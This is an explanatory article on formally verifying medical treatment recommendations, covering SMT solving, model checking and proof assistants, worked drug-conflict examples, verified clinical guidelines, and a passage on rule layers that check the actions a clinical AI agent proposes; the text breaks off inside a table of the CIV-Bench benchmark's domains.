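# Formal Verification of AI Treatment Recommendations in Medicine

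## What it means to prove something about a treatment recommendation

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers developed it for computer hardware and software, and researchers have since applied it to programs that recommend medical treatment. Some of these programs are clinical guidelines in a form that a computer can run. Some are neural networks that set drug doses using a calculation learned from examples. Others choose treatments in intensive care using a strategy learned from past patient records. The most recent are language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, which give their advice in ordinary prose.

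The usual way to check such a program is to run it on test cases and count the mistakes, but this covers only the cases that someone tried. A proof covers every case that a mathematical description of the system allows. The difference can be large. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) reports that an automatic test generator found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers (programs that translate source code into machine code). It found none in the verified parts of CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness.

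A proof of this kind needs a model of the system, a specification, and a method for checking the model against the specification. The model is a mathematical description of what the system does. For a set of rules, it can be a formula that gives the recommendation for each patient record. If the requirement concerns what happens in the body after a dose, the model must also include the patient, for instance as an equation for how fast the drug leaves the blood. The specification is the requirement written in formal logic. To check the model, an algorithm or a person using proof-checking software either proves that the model always meets the requirement or finds a case where it fails.

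In *Turing Lecture*, Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis look back on one such method, model checking, which won them the 2007 Turing Award. Sifakis divides the work into much the same three tasks and says the model should be faithful, meaning that whatever one verifies of the model also holds for the real system. Engineers can generate a faithful model of a chip almost directly from its design files. Software is harder to model because someone has to define precisely what the programming language means and then simplify. A patient has no design files, and the equations used to model one are estimated from clinical data.

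### An example with three rules

Take an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, and three rules about it.

- Rule A recommends the drug for joint pain.
- Rule B blocks the drug for patients on an anticoagulant (a blood thinner), because the combination can cause serious bleeding. It outranks rule A.
- Rule C recommends the drug for acute gout. It outranks rule B.

Each rule looks reasonable alone. The gout and the joint pain are invented, but the fault is based on a synthetic test case in *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), a preprint about rule layers around clinical AI agents. In that case's medication rule set, a higher-priority rule brings back a drug that a safety rule had blocked for a patient on an anticoagulant.

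Propositional logic is enough to write this down. It has variables that are either true or false, and it joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "exactly when" (↔). Let *pain*, *gout* and *anticoag* stand for the three facts about the patient and *drug* for the recommendation. With the priorities worked in, the rules become:

drug ↔ gout ∨ (pain ∧ ¬anticoag)

The requirement is that no patient on an anticoagulant gets the drug:

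¬(anticoag ∧ drug)

To prove that this holds for everyone, one asks whether it fails for anyone. That means asserting the rules together with the negation of the requirement:

(drug ↔ gout ∨ (pain ∧ ¬anticoag)) ∧ anticoag ∧ drug

This formula goes to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. Z3 is a common one. The reasoning is short enough to follow by hand. The variable *anticoag* has to be true, so the bracket with *pain* in it is false. But *drug* has to be true as well, and only *gout* is left to make it so. The solver answers "satisfiable" and returns an assignment:

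anticoag = true, gout = true, pain = true, drug = true

This is a counterexample, a specific patient for whom the requirement fails. The patient takes a blood thinner, has gout, and receives a prescription that can cause bleeding. Anyone can confirm this by running the three rules on that record. The solver could equally have returned *pain* = false, because the formula doesn't link gout to pain. That would look odd to a doctor, since acute gout hurts. Adding the constraint that gout implies pain rules out this odd case, and that constraint is already a very small model of the patient.

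The repair is to let the block outrank everything:

drug ↔ ¬anticoag ∧ (gout ∨ pain)

With the negated requirement asserted, *anticoag* must now be true and, through *drug*, also false. No assignment satisfies both conditions, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". Three yes-or-no facts give eight possible patients, four of whom take no anticoagulant and so cannot break the requirement. The table shows the results for the other four.

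| Patient on an anticoagulant | Original rules | Repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gout and joint pain | Drug recommended | No drug |
| Gout, no joint pain recorded | Drug recommended | No drug |
| Joint pain only | No drug | No drug |
| Neither | No drug | No drug |

A formula is satisfiable if some assignment makes it true and valid if every assignment does, so a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. *Propositional Logic*, a tutorial page for Z3, uses this equivalence to prove that if p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r. Eight possible patients could be checked by hand, but forty yes-or-no facts describe more than a trillion. The contradiction between "on an anticoagulant" and "not on an anticoagulant" is still just as short, and a solver does not have to check the patients one at a time to find it.

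The proof covers every patient the variables can describe, but it guarantees less than that may suggest. If a patient takes an anticoagulant and the record omits it, *anticoag* is false and the repaired rules will still recommend the drug. The repaired rules also now recommend nothing for a patient with gout who is recorded as taking an anticoagulant. The requirement allows this, as it would allow rules that never recommended anything. Preventing it would take another requirement, that every patient with gout gets some treatment, and the rules would then need a different drug to recommend.

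### SMT solving, model checking and interactive proof

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver has a core that handles only true-or-false variables. The core guesses a value for one variable, works out what that forces on the others, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. A second component, the theory solver, handles numbers. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, an introduction to the field, works through a formula with the same structure as this one: the patient is not 18 or over, and the patient is either 18 or over or 50 or over. The core treats "18 or over" and "50 or over" as unrelated variables, so it sets the first to false and the second to true. The theory solver rejects this because nobody aged 50 or over is under 18, and it adds that fact to the formula. The core then finds no other values to try, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable". SMT solving suits rules with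 thresholds, where a decision depends on a finite record, and it runs without human help once the rules are in logic.

The meaning of "unsatisfiable" depends on what was asserted. *Model Checking Clinical Decision Support Systems Using SMT* (2019) used Z3 to check whether a rule's condition could ever hold. Z3 flagged one condition as unsatisfiable because it required an age of both at most 18 and at least 50. That result revealed a fault, since no patient could ever trigger the rule. The same mistake in the assumptions about patients would be worse. No patient could satisfy them, so the solver would return "unsatisfiable" for the negation of any requirement, and every proof would succeed. A careful user therefore first checks that the rules and assumptions are consistent with at least one possible patient.

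Model checking suits systems that change over time. The model is a graph in which each node is a state (a care plan with certain items open, say) and each arrow is a step the system can take. Temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at some time", expresses the requirement. Safety properties have the form "nothing bad ever happens", and liveness properties the form "something good eventually happens". To find every state from which follow-up is inevitable, the checker starts with the states where follow-up has taken place, adds each state whose every next step leads into that set, and repeats until the set stops growing. When a requirement fails, most checkers produce a trace of the steps that led to the failure, and Clarke remarks that some people use model checking for this feature alone. The main obstacle is the number of states, since ten components with ten states each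 can give ten billion combinations. Bounded model checking gets around this by looking only a fixed number of steps ahead. It finds faults quickly, but finding none in the first 20 steps doesn't rule out a fault at step 21 unless a further argument does so.

A variant, probabilistic model checking, attaches a probability to each arrow. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) illustrates it with a toy patient who has four states: start, intermediate, survival and death. One treatment leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to the intermediate state with probability 0.7, and from there the patient survives with probability 0.8. The chance of survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. The other treatment leads to death with probability 0.6 and otherwise to the intermediate state, so the chance of survival is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The property "the patient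 survives with probability at least 0.8" is therefore true of a policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) if it chooses the first treatment but not if it chooses the second. The checker can also compute the highest survival probability that any policy could achieve, which here is 0.86.

In interactive proof, a person uses a proof assistant such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or Lean to write the definitions, the theorem and the steps of the proof, usually with a lot of automated help. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against the rules of logic. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), a paper about a proof in Lean, explains that the automation doesn't need to be trusted, because the kernel rejects any bad proof it produces. The approach suits claims that can't be checked by searching every case, such as those about an unlimited number of doses or about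 equations over the real numbers. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses Rocq to show that, in its model, a dosing controller never raises the concentration of the antibiotic vancomycin above a toxic limit, however many doses it gives. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. If the concentration is within the limit before a dose, and the dose can't add more than the remaining margin, the concentration will still be within the limit before the next dose. The drawback of interactive proof is the labour it takes. Ringer and colleagues put the first correctness proofs for one operating-system kernel at around 20 person-years, and by 2014 the specifications and proofs ran to 480,000 lines.

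### Soundness, completeness and abstention

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it always returns a proof or a counterexample for the class of problems it accepts. A verifier may return "unknown" when it cannot decide, so one that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. Random testing is unsound if the tester reports that a property holds because a thousand samples showed no violation, since the next sample may violate it.

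In medicine, unsoundness seems clearly worse than incompleteness, because an unsound verifier can give a wrong answer, while an incomplete one leaves the question open for someone to look into. The solver-based method in *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* is complete for single decisions over finite records, but it may hit a time limit and abstain on rules that run across many visits. During the study, the team discovered that their own verifier had briefly reported a timeout as "holds", and they fixed it. The mistake was in the ordinary code around the solver, not in the mathematics of SMT solving, and the code that translates clinical rules into constraints could contain the same kind of mistake.

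Simplifying a model can make verification incomplete while keeping it sound. Suppose the simplified model allows every run of the detailed model, plus some extra ones. Any property that holds on every run of the simplified model then holds on every run of the detailed one. But a counterexample may be one of the extra runs, which the detailed model does not allow. Clarke calls such counterexamples spurious. The remedy is to replay each counterexample on the detailed model and refine the simplified model if the counterexample does not reproduce.

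### Kinds of property

The requirements that researchers have tried to prove about treatment recommendations fall into a fairly small number of types.

| Property | Clinical instance | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No contraindicated pair | The rules never give an anti-inflammatory to a patient on an anticoagulant | One patient record |
| No uncovered patient | Every patient with acute gout gets some recommendation | One patient record |
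| Dose bound | No dose takes the vancomycin concentration above the toxic limit | A patient state and the dose that follows |
| Monotonicity | Marking a vital sign "unknown" never lowers the urgency of a case | Two records that differ in one entry |
| Persistence over time | A documented housing problem stays on the care plan until someone resolves it | A sequence of visits |
| Probability of an outcome | Under this policy, a patient with sepsis survives with probability at least 0.8 | A computed probability below 0.8 |
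| Entailment | The findings in a report logically force its conclusion | A situation where the findings are true and the conclusion is false |

Some of these need a more complex setup than the gout example. Monotonicity compares two patients, so the solver uses two copies of the rules, one for the full record and one for the record with a gap. Persistence needs a model that includes time. Claims about probability are unusual because no single patient can refute them. One death, for example, is consistent with a survival rate of 86%. Entailment can use the same setup as the gout example. The solver checks the findings together with the negation of the conclusion, and if the combination is unsatisfiable, the conclusion follows.

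### What the proof is about

Two proofs about the same medical product can be about different things, and a reader who confuses them will think more has been proved about the product than actually has.

The rules are the easiest part to verify because they are finite and explicit, and a solver can check them for every input they accept. But if a language model extracts from the clinical notes whether the patient takes an anticoagulant, a proof about the rules does not guarantee that the extracted answer is correct.

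A trained model consists of many numerical weights, with no rules to inspect. A verifier can still encode the network's arithmetic as constraints and search for an input that breaks the requirement, though exact methods do not scale to the largest networks. In the vancomycin study, the requirement is that if the current concentration is within the limit, the network's proposed dose must not push it over. This requirement covers a single decision, and Sirman and colleagues stress that network verifiers analyze the network in isolation and cannot track how doses accumulate in the body.

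Another approach is to check a single output. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) does this for decisions about whether a patient may enrol in a clinical trial. A solver combines the trial's criteria with facts extracted from the patient's record, and returns a decision with its derivation. It also lists the assumptions it made where the record lacked information, and the easiest set of changes to the facts or assumptions that would reverse the decision. A doctor can check this result line by line, but it gives no assurance about the next patient, whose facts will be different.

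The most ambitious object of proof is the loop of system and patient, in which the system gives a dose, the patient's state changes, and the system responds to the new state. The invariant in the vancomycin proof is a property of this loop, and so is a survival probability in Gross's work, where a policy acts on a model of sepsis that researchers built from about 17,000 patient records. Of the four objects, this one comes closest to what a patient would want to know about. It also depends most on the patient model, since an error in the model's equations or probabilities carries over to the theorem.

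### Why "correct" is not yet a property

The table does not list "the recommendation is correct" as a requirement because a solver cannot check a sentence that contains no variables or conditions on them. Someone first has to define correctness in terms of things the model records. It might mean agreement with a published guideline, the highest chance of survival, or what a specialist would have prescribed. These definitions can favor different treatments for the same patient, and proof that a recommendation meets one is no evidence that it meets another.

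*Checking the Quality of Clinical Guidelines using Automated Reasoning Tools* (2008) splits the quality of a diabetes treatment into separate formal criteria, one of which is whether the treatment is consistent with medical background knowledge. For a patient whose insulin-producing cells are exhausted, combining two oral drugs with insulin might restore normal blood glucose. But the same result was provable for insulin alone, so the guideline failed one of the criteria. It would have passed if "correct" had meant only that the treatment might work.

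A precise definition can still be the wrong one. "Never an anti-inflammatory with an anticoagulant" is easy to verify, but *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* concedes that real contraindications are often conditional, and a specification that omits the conditions will forbid treatment that a good doctor would give. Translating requirements into logic adds further errors, particularly when a language model does the translating. The kernel of a proof assistant cannot catch these errors. In an example from *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, if someone has defined multiplication wrongly, the kernel will still accept a valid proof about the wrong operation. Software can automatically check whether a set of requirements is free of contradiction, but Sifakis writes that there is no consensus on what it would mean for the set to be complete, in the sense of omitting nothing important.

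## Clinical guidelines checked for gaps, contradictions and drug conflicts

A clinical guideline sets out how to diagnose and treat a condition, usually in prose, tables and flowcharts. A hospital that wants software to give advice based on a guideline must first rewrite it in a language a computer can run. Researchers have been trying to verify these rewritten versions since the early 2000s. The rules resemble those in the gout example, but there are many more of them, they cover days or years of care, and they are meant for doctors, who can fill in what the text leaves out.

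*Checking the quality of clinical guidelines* distinguishes two ways to check a guideline. One is to translate a particular guideline into logic and check properties specific to the disease it covers. The other is to write down general requirements for any good guideline, such as never prescribing a redundant drug, and check whether the guideline meets them. The diabetes result described earlier, in which insulin alone did as well as insulin with two oral drugs, came from the second method.

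### A jaundice guideline in Asbru and KIV

The European project Protocure translated whole guidelines. The team chose two that already had a good reputation (ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues, 2006, *Improving medical protocols by formal methods*). Dutch family doctors used one, on type 2 diabetes, every day. The other was the American Academy of Pediatrics guideline on jaundice in healthy newborns. Jaundice comes from a build-up of bilirubin, a yellow pigment, in the blood. It often clears up without treatment, but high bilirubin levels can harm the brain, so doctors treat them with phototherapy (light that breaks bilirubin down) or, at the highest levels, an exchange transfusion, which replaces the baby's blood.

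The guideline was ten pages long and included a flowchart, two tables and a list of risk factors. The team first rewrote it in Asbru, a language for medical protocols that represents a guideline as a hierarchy of plans. Each plan has intentions, conditions for starting and stopping, and a body of actions or smaller plans. The plan for intensive phototherapy, for example, can start if bilirubin is in the range that calls for it, or if ordinary phototherapy has failed. One of its intentions is to lower bilirubin by at least 1 mg/dl within four to six hours. The plan aborts if bilirubin has not fallen after four hours. Its body is a single instruction to the clinician. The finished model had about 40 plans and took up 18 pages even in a simplified notation.

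Most of the faults came to light during this rewriting. The team counted every point that prevented a satisfactory reading of the text.

| Type of fault | Jaundice | Diabetes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 1 | 4 | The flowchart uses "jaundiced" and "clinically jaundiced" without saying whether they mean the same |
| Incompleteness | 10 | 38 | A "rapid" rise in bilirubin is a risk factor, but the text doesn't say how fast is rapid |
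| Inconsistency | 6 | 0 | Babies with jaundice in their first 24 hours fall outside the guideline, which then recommends a blood test for them |
| Redundancy | 0 | 2 | Removing part of the text would change no recommendation |

The team found these 61 faults in two respected guidelines before it had proved anything. The project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database, gives the number of errors uncovered as the measure of success. By that measure, most of the success came from having to write the guidelines down precisely. Ten Teije and colleagues more or less concede this when they write that the next step, translation into the theorem prover KIV, did not strictly improve the original text.

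KIV is a proof assistant, like Rocq or Isabelle. Before using it, the team had to give Asbru a formal semantics, an exact account of when a plan becomes ready, starts, completes or aborts. They then turned each Asbru plan into a small program in KIV. This translation took far less effort than the Asbru modeling, and software could have done up to 80% of it.

The first property they tried to prove was the intention of the phototherapy plan, that bilirubin falls by at least 1 mg/dl within four to six hours while the plan is active. After several failed attempts, which exposed errors in how they had written the intention, KIV proved it automatically in more than a thousand steps. The property holds largely because the plan aborts if bilirubin doesn't fall, and the claim covers only plans that are still running, so it would hold even if the lamp were broken.

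The other property came from a separate committee, which had published 11 criteria for judging jaundice care. One criterion says that staff should draw no more than one blood sample for bilirubin after phototherapy ends. The attempt to prove that the guideline meets this criterion failed and produced a counterexample. The guideline asks for a new bilirubin value every 12 to 24 hours during treatment, so a baby who has phototherapy once and then stays under observation for more than 24 hours can have two samples taken.

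The team studied the failed proof to find out what they would have to assume for the criterion to hold. They needed three assumptions:

- Bilirubin is normal when phototherapy stops.
- Observation lasts less than 24 hours.
- Bilirubin is still normal after phototherapy and observation.

With these assumptions added, the proof succeeded in thousands of steps. Medical experts reviewed the assumptions and agreed that they hold for most newborns. The excluded babies include those whose bilirubin rises again, and a doctor would presumably want a second blood test for them. The earlier proof may therefore have failed as much because of the criterion as because of the guideline. A list of conditions under which the two documents agree still seems more useful than knowing only whether they agree, and testing on sample patients seems unlikely to have produced such a list.

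Three medical experts then judged how much the faults mattered. According to the paper's abstract, they found the problems serious, but the detailed results are more mixed. They did not consider most of the jaundice faults clinically serious, although one expert, who also develops guidelines, thought some showed a lack of care. They considered about half the diabetes faults very serious and one extremely serious.

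Formalizing two guidelines and verifying a handful of their properties took more than a person-year and required a medical expert, a knowledge engineer and a specialist in KIV. Protocure's *Project objectives* describes this phase as a one-year pilot. In the second phase, the researchers added model checking, which doesn't need a person to guide the proof.

### Schedules that cannot be carried out

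Some contradictions are only about timing, as when a guideline puts A before B, B before C and C before A. Nobody can follow such a guideline, but the three statements may be pages apart. Anselma, Bottrighi and colleagues (2015), in *A Hybrid Approach to the Verification of Computer Interpretable Guidelines*, argue that different kinds of guideline knowledge need different methods. They use model checking for medical properties, such as whether a guideline works for a certain type of patient, and probabilistic models for claims about likelihood. They check schedules with a simpler and faster method.

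Their example is chemotherapy for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The patient has six cycles, each with 5 days of treatment and 23 days of rest, so the whole course takes 6 × 28 = 168 days. If S is the start of the course and E its end, then E − S must equal 168. Now suppose that someone revising the guideline adds a requirement to finish within 20 weeks, or 140 days. The constraints now include:

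E − S ≤ 140

S − E ≤ −168

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −28, which is impossible. A standard algorithm, Floyd–Warshall, finds every contradiction of this form by computing the tightest bound between each pair of time points. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of points, so it is practical for a guideline with hundreds of actions.

Repetition makes this harder. In each cycle the patient takes one drug, melphalan, twice a day for 5 days, for a total of 60 doses over the course. Anselma and colleagues store the repeating pattern once instead of listing every dose. The pattern has its own small network of time points, which they attach to the network for the whole course. The algorithm then checks the networks from the top down, starting with the whole course, because a pattern can be consistent by itself and still not fit into the time the course allows.

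### Verifying the program that runs

Protocure modelled a printed guideline in Asbru, translated the model into KIV, and verified the translation. If a hospital had written its own software from the guideline, the proofs would not have applied to that software. In *MediK*, Saxena, Song and Sha (2023) try to remove some of these steps with a guideline language whose programs people can both run and verify.

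They built the language, also called MediK, in K, a framework for defining programming languages. The designer writes the grammar and the rules for how each statement changes a running program's state. K then derives an interpreter, a model checker and a deductive verifier from that one definition. The interpreter runs a guideline by the same rules that the verifier uses in proofs, and a change to the language carries over to all the tools.

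The guideline they encoded is for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and comes from the emergency care of children at the Children's Hospital of Illinois. In the simplified version that they publish, staff check three groups of signs:

- heart rate, pulse quality and blood pressure
- temperature
- mental state, how quickly color returns to pressed skin, and high-risk conditions such as cancer

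The guideline flags a child as potentially septic if every group contains at least one abnormal value. The cutoffs depend on age. A heart rate is too high if it exceeds 205 in a newborn or 100 in a 13-year-old.

Even this small rule has consequences that a reader might miss. It does not flag a confused child with an infection and low blood pressure if the child's temperature is 37 °C, because the temperature group is normal. There may be good clinical reasons for that, but if someone specified that such a child must always be flagged, a solver would return this case as a counterexample.

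Treatment involves several processes at once, since staff give fluids and antibiotics while still screening for shock. MediK represents each flowchart as a state machine, with a state for each box and a transition for each arrow, and the machines exchange messages. Model checking suits such systems because their faults often depend on the order of events.

The fluid flowchart illustrates the kind of property one could prove. A child gets at most 20 ml of saline per kilogram of body weight at a time, and in the chart a total above 40 ml/kg is a sign to stop and consider other drugs. Suppose staff may repeat the dose only while the total is at most 40 ml/kg. The total can still exceed 40, because two full doses bring it to exactly 40 and a third is then allowed. But one could prove that it never exceeds 60, since no dose starts from above 40 and none adds more than 20.

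Saxena and colleagues report that their system satisfies the safety properties they wanted, and they believe it is the first sepsis management system with such guarantees. The hospital supplied the guideline and worked with them on the software. An ethics board had approved the system, but it had not yet been tested in clinical simulations, so the proofs came before any evidence about how staff would use it.

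A language of this kind largely removes the gap between the program and its verified model, which is a real gain over Protocure. The paper suggests that it also leaves no gap between the guideline and the program, which seems too strong. Somebody still has to read the hospital's document and write the MediK program, and if they copy 205 as 250, every tool will use 250.

Another way to involve clinicians is to let them keep working with diagrams. In the abstracts of the *2024 MCBK North American chapter meeting* (2025), Mercer, Pierson and Butler describe software that translates workflow diagrams into the input language of SPIN, a model checker, and then shows any flaw on the original diagram. They demonstrate it on remote monitoring of patients at home, using a requirement adapted from US guidance on treating COVID-19 outside hospital. Medical staff can read and criticize a diagram without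 learning temporal logic, although the abstract includes no results from staff doing so.

### Two guidelines for one patient

A guideline can pass all these checks and still be dangerous when combined with another. Most guidelines cover a single disease, but more than a quarter of Americans, and 80% of those over 65, have several chronic conditions, according to Bierman, Carlson and colleagues in the *2024 MCBK North American chapter meeting* abstracts.

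Wilk, Michalowski and colleagues have studied such clashes using the case of a patient with a duodenal ulcer, an open sore just beyond the stomach, who then has a transient ischemic attack (TIA). A TIA briefly interrupts the blood supply to part of the brain and raises the risk of a stroke. The TIA guideline calls for aspirin to prevent clots, but the ulcer guideline calls for stopping aspirin because it can make the ulcer bleed.

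Their approach uses first-order logic, which adds to propositional logic the ability to make statements about all objects of some kind. One line can then cover a whole class of drugs:

for every drug d: ulcer ∧ irritant(d) → ¬take(d)

The arrow means "implies", so a patient with an ulcer takes no drug that irritates the stomach or gut lining. This formula and the fact irritant(aspirin) give the first line of a much simplified version of the case. The second line comes from the TIA guideline.

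ulcer → ¬take(aspirin)

TIA → take(aspirin)

For a patient with only one of the conditions, a solver finds a plan that satisfies both lines. If *ulcer* and *TIA* are both true, *take(aspirin)* must be both true and false, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". The formula contains only the patient and the two guidelines, with no negated requirement, so this result means that no treatment plan can follow both guidelines. Many solvers also list the lines involved in the contradiction, so the clinician knows where to look.

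The solver can't repair the conflict from the guidelines alone, because neither of them mentions the other disease. Someone has to supply the extra medical knowledge. Suppose a specialist adds the rule that patients with both conditions should take clopidogrel, another drug that prevents clots, in place of aspirin. The TIA line then splits in two:

TIA ∧ ¬ulcer → take(aspirin)

TIA ∧ ulcer → take(clopidogrel)

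The formula is now satisfiable, with clopidogrel and no aspirin. This shows that at least one acceptable plan exists. To show that every plan the revised rules allow is acceptable, one asserts the rules, both diagnoses and the negation of what the patient needs:

take(aspirin) ∨ ¬(take(aspirin) ∨ take(clopidogrel))

The formula is true if the patient takes aspirin or has no protection against clots. The ulcer rule excludes aspirin and the new TIA rule guarantees clopidogrel, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the revised plan passes.

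Another specialist might prefer to keep the aspirin and add a drug that suppresses stomach acid. This plan would also pass the check if the ulcer rule were revised to permit aspirin with such a drug. Clinical trials, not the logical check, would have to determine which plan leads to fewer strokes and bleeds.

A plan can also pass because the model lacks a fact. Ulcer patients often take omeprazole, an acid-suppressing drug. It interferes with the enzyme that converts clopidogrel into its active form, and US prescribing information advises against the combination. If the ulcer guideline adds omeprazole, the revised plan contains both drugs and still passes, because no line in the formula mentions the interaction. Adding one brings back the contradiction:

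¬(take(omeprazole) ∧ take(clopidogrel))

The remedy could be a different acid-suppressing drug. But the solver finds a conflict only if someone has entered the interaction, so "no conflict found" applies only to the listed interactions. Interactions that occur only when three drugs are combined, or that matter only above a certain dose, are easier to leave out and harder to write down.

The example also leaves out time. A patient might avoid aspirin now and restart it when the ulcer has healed, but a single true-or-false variable for each drug cannot express that change. MitPlan, a later system from Wilk, Michalowski and colleagues, uses automated planning to search for a sequence of steps that takes the patient from the present state to the goals of both guidelines.

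Bowles and Caminati use an SMT solver for a similar search. They represent each guideline as a graph of treatment steps and look for a path through each graph that minimizes harmful interactions in the combined treatment. This gives an answer even when no conflict-free plan exists, which is probably common for patients with many diseases. They also use the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that their SMT encoding is correct, which addresses the earlier concern that mistakes tend to occur in the code around a solver.

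Even guidelines for the same disease can disagree. Galopin, Bouaud and colleagues compared three French-language guidelines on high blood pressure in *Using an Ontological Modeling to Evaluate the Consistency of Clinical Practice Guidelines*. They extracted the rules by hand and listed every patient profile the guidelines covered, so that they could compare the advice for the same kind of patient instead of the wording.

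### How many patients a guideline covers

*Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 47 studies, also uses patient profiles. It reports that traditional guidelines explicitly covered only 12.6% of theoretical profiles. This figure does not measure the share of actual patients whom guidelines can help.

The figure comes from *Consequences of the Verification of Completeness in Clinical Practice Guideline Modeling* (Bouaud, Séroussi and colleagues, 2009) and concerns one system, which advises French family doctors on high blood pressure. Its developers had checked the rules for completeness, meaning that every combination of patient characteristics in the model had to lead to a recommendation. Where the French guidelines gave none, a medical expert provided one.

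Bouaud and colleagues then classified each profile by whether its recommendation was explicit in the guidelines and supported by evidence, explicit but supported only by professional consensus, or the expert's own. The 12.6% combines the first two groups. Researchers working on the same system counted 44,571 theoretical profiles and also classified 435 actual patients, with a very different result.

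| Source of the recommendation | Theoretical profiles | Actual patients |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline, supported by evidence | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Guideline, supported by consensus | 12.1% | 46.9% |
| Expert only | 87.4% | 44.8% |

Altammami and colleagues report in their table of results that the guidelines covered about 55% of actual patients. Patients cluster in the common profiles, which guideline authors naturally write for. Counting profiles instead of patients gives a rare combination of conditions the same weight as a common one.

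The percentage also depends on how finely the model divides patients up. If someone adds a yes-or-no characteristic that splits every uncovered profile in two and leaves the covered ones alone, coverage drops from 12.6% to about 6.7% (12.6 out of 187.4), although no patient's treatment has changed. The share of actual patients who are uncovered, which is still high at 45%, is not affected in this way and better indicates how often a doctor will find that the guideline has no recommendation for a patient.

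A proof that the system always gives a recommendation could succeed here only because an expert had filled the gaps in the guidelines. Bouaud and colleagues state that recommendations for these gaps can only be expert-based. A system with a perfect score for completeness may therefore be giving nearly half of its patients advice that no guideline contains. Users can't tell which advice this is unless the software shows the source of each recommendation.

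### Vague wording, exceptions and revisions

A gap is easy to recognize once someone lists the profiles, but vague wording causes trouble earlier, when someone tries to write the rule. *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* describes an attempt to encode the reasons not to give a stroke patient clot-dissolving drugs. The researchers left out five of the rules because some used words such as "unclear" and "major" and others lacked a time limit, such as how recent a "recent" severe hemorrhage has to be. The encoded rules gave the right results on 49 invented patients, but that check did not cover the five missing rules, which may well be the ones doctors most need help with.

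Guideline authors sometimes choose vague words deliberately. Ten Teije and colleagues accept that a guideline may leave room for differences between doctors or hospitals, and ask only that its authors make this explicit. The person encoding a vague term has two options, and each weakens the proof. The first is to pick a number, such as three months for "recent", which makes the model precise enough for a solver to check but adds a decision that the guideline's authors did not make. The second is to treat "recent severe hemorrhage" as a yes-or-no question for the doctor. A proof then covers both answers, but two doctors may answer differently about the same patient and so choose different treatments, even though the theorem holds for both.

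Exceptions raise the same choice. Asbru lets a plan wait for the clinician's confirmation before it starts, which leaves the decision to a person. Many reasonable guidelines will fail a property that must hold whatever the clinician decides, because a clinician could refuse every treatment. If the proof instead assumes that the clinician follows the advice, it doesn't cover cases in which a good doctor departs from that advice.

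These choices can produce very different rules. Altammami and colleagues list a French comparison of two sets of rules for high blood pressure, one written by hand and one derived through a structured markup of the guideline. The sets were of similar size, 98 and 104 rules, but only 37% had identical logic. Both sets could be free of contradictions, but a hospital could still learn little about one from a proof about the other.

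Guidelines also change after they have been encoded. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its jaundice guideline in 1994 and replaced it in 2004, two years before the main Protocure paper appeared in print. Altammami and colleagues say that manual encoding takes months and is prone to errors. "Living" guidelines, which are meant to be updated continuously as evidence arrives, make the problem worse. One response is to use version control, so that a new version inherits the logic of unchanged passages and only the modified text needs encoding again. Another is to keep the national guideline and local adaptations in separate layers, so that updating one doesn't require rewriting the other. Language models can also draft the encoding, though they make errors too.

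Even when the encoding is reused, a revision to one passage can invalidate old proofs about the whole guideline. For example, a new limit on the length of a course can contradict a dosing schedule pages away. Rerunning every check after each edit takes little effort with an SMT solver or a model checker. An interactive proof with thousands of steps may need a specialist to repair it, which makes the KIV approach less suitable for guidelines that change often.

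No one yet knows how large these costs are in practice. None of the 47 studies that Altammami and colleagues reviewed had tested an automated component inside a working guideline program, and none had connected all the steps, from finding new evidence to encoding and appraising the recommendations.

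## Safety rules around a clinical AI agent: the CIV-Bench study

Guideline software applies fixed rules, but hospitals are now trying out agents, language models that can act through other software. An agent might order a test, set a patient's urgency level or close an item on a care plan. Proving anything useful about the model itself is very hard, because it has billions of weights and accepts any text as input. One alternative is to let the model propose actions and allow only those that satisfy a small set of explicit rules.

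The model reads the notes and proposes an action in a fixed format, such as a prescription for ibuprofen. The rule layer, which is ordinary software, looks up the facts it needs and either passes the action on or blocks it. Let x stand for the facts and a for the proposed action. R(x, a) means that the rules let the action pass, and S(x, a) that it is safe by some stated definition. A solver then searches for values that satisfy

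R(x, a) ∧ ¬S(x, a)

If there are none, no unsafe action can pass. The formula doesn't include the language model, and a can be any action the model is able to propose. The proof therefore holds however poor the model's proposals are, even after the hospital switches to a newer model. But it assumes that every action goes through the rules and that the facts in x are true.

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?*, the June 2026 preprint behind the earlier anticoagulant example, measures how well a solver can check rule layers of this kind. It has not been peer reviewed. Its authors work for Waymark, an organization that provides free social and medical services to patients on Medicaid, the US insurance program for people with low incomes. They built CIV-Bench, a public collection of 832 small rule systems, each paired with a safety property. The property fails in 612 systems and holds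 in 220. The benchmark compares ways of finding faults in the rules and does not involve an agent.

### Rule systems with known answers

The items cover eight domains, half of them medical and half social or behavioral.

| Domain | Property |
|---|---|
| Triage with missing data | Marking a critical value "unknown" never lowers the urgency |
| Medication | The rules never recommend a contraindicated pair of drugs |
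| Tests | Certain warning presentations always get their mandatory tests |
| Possible diagnoses | A red-flag presentation always keeps the dangerous diagnoses on the list |
| Mental health | A sign of self-harm always escalates and never ranks below a routine task |
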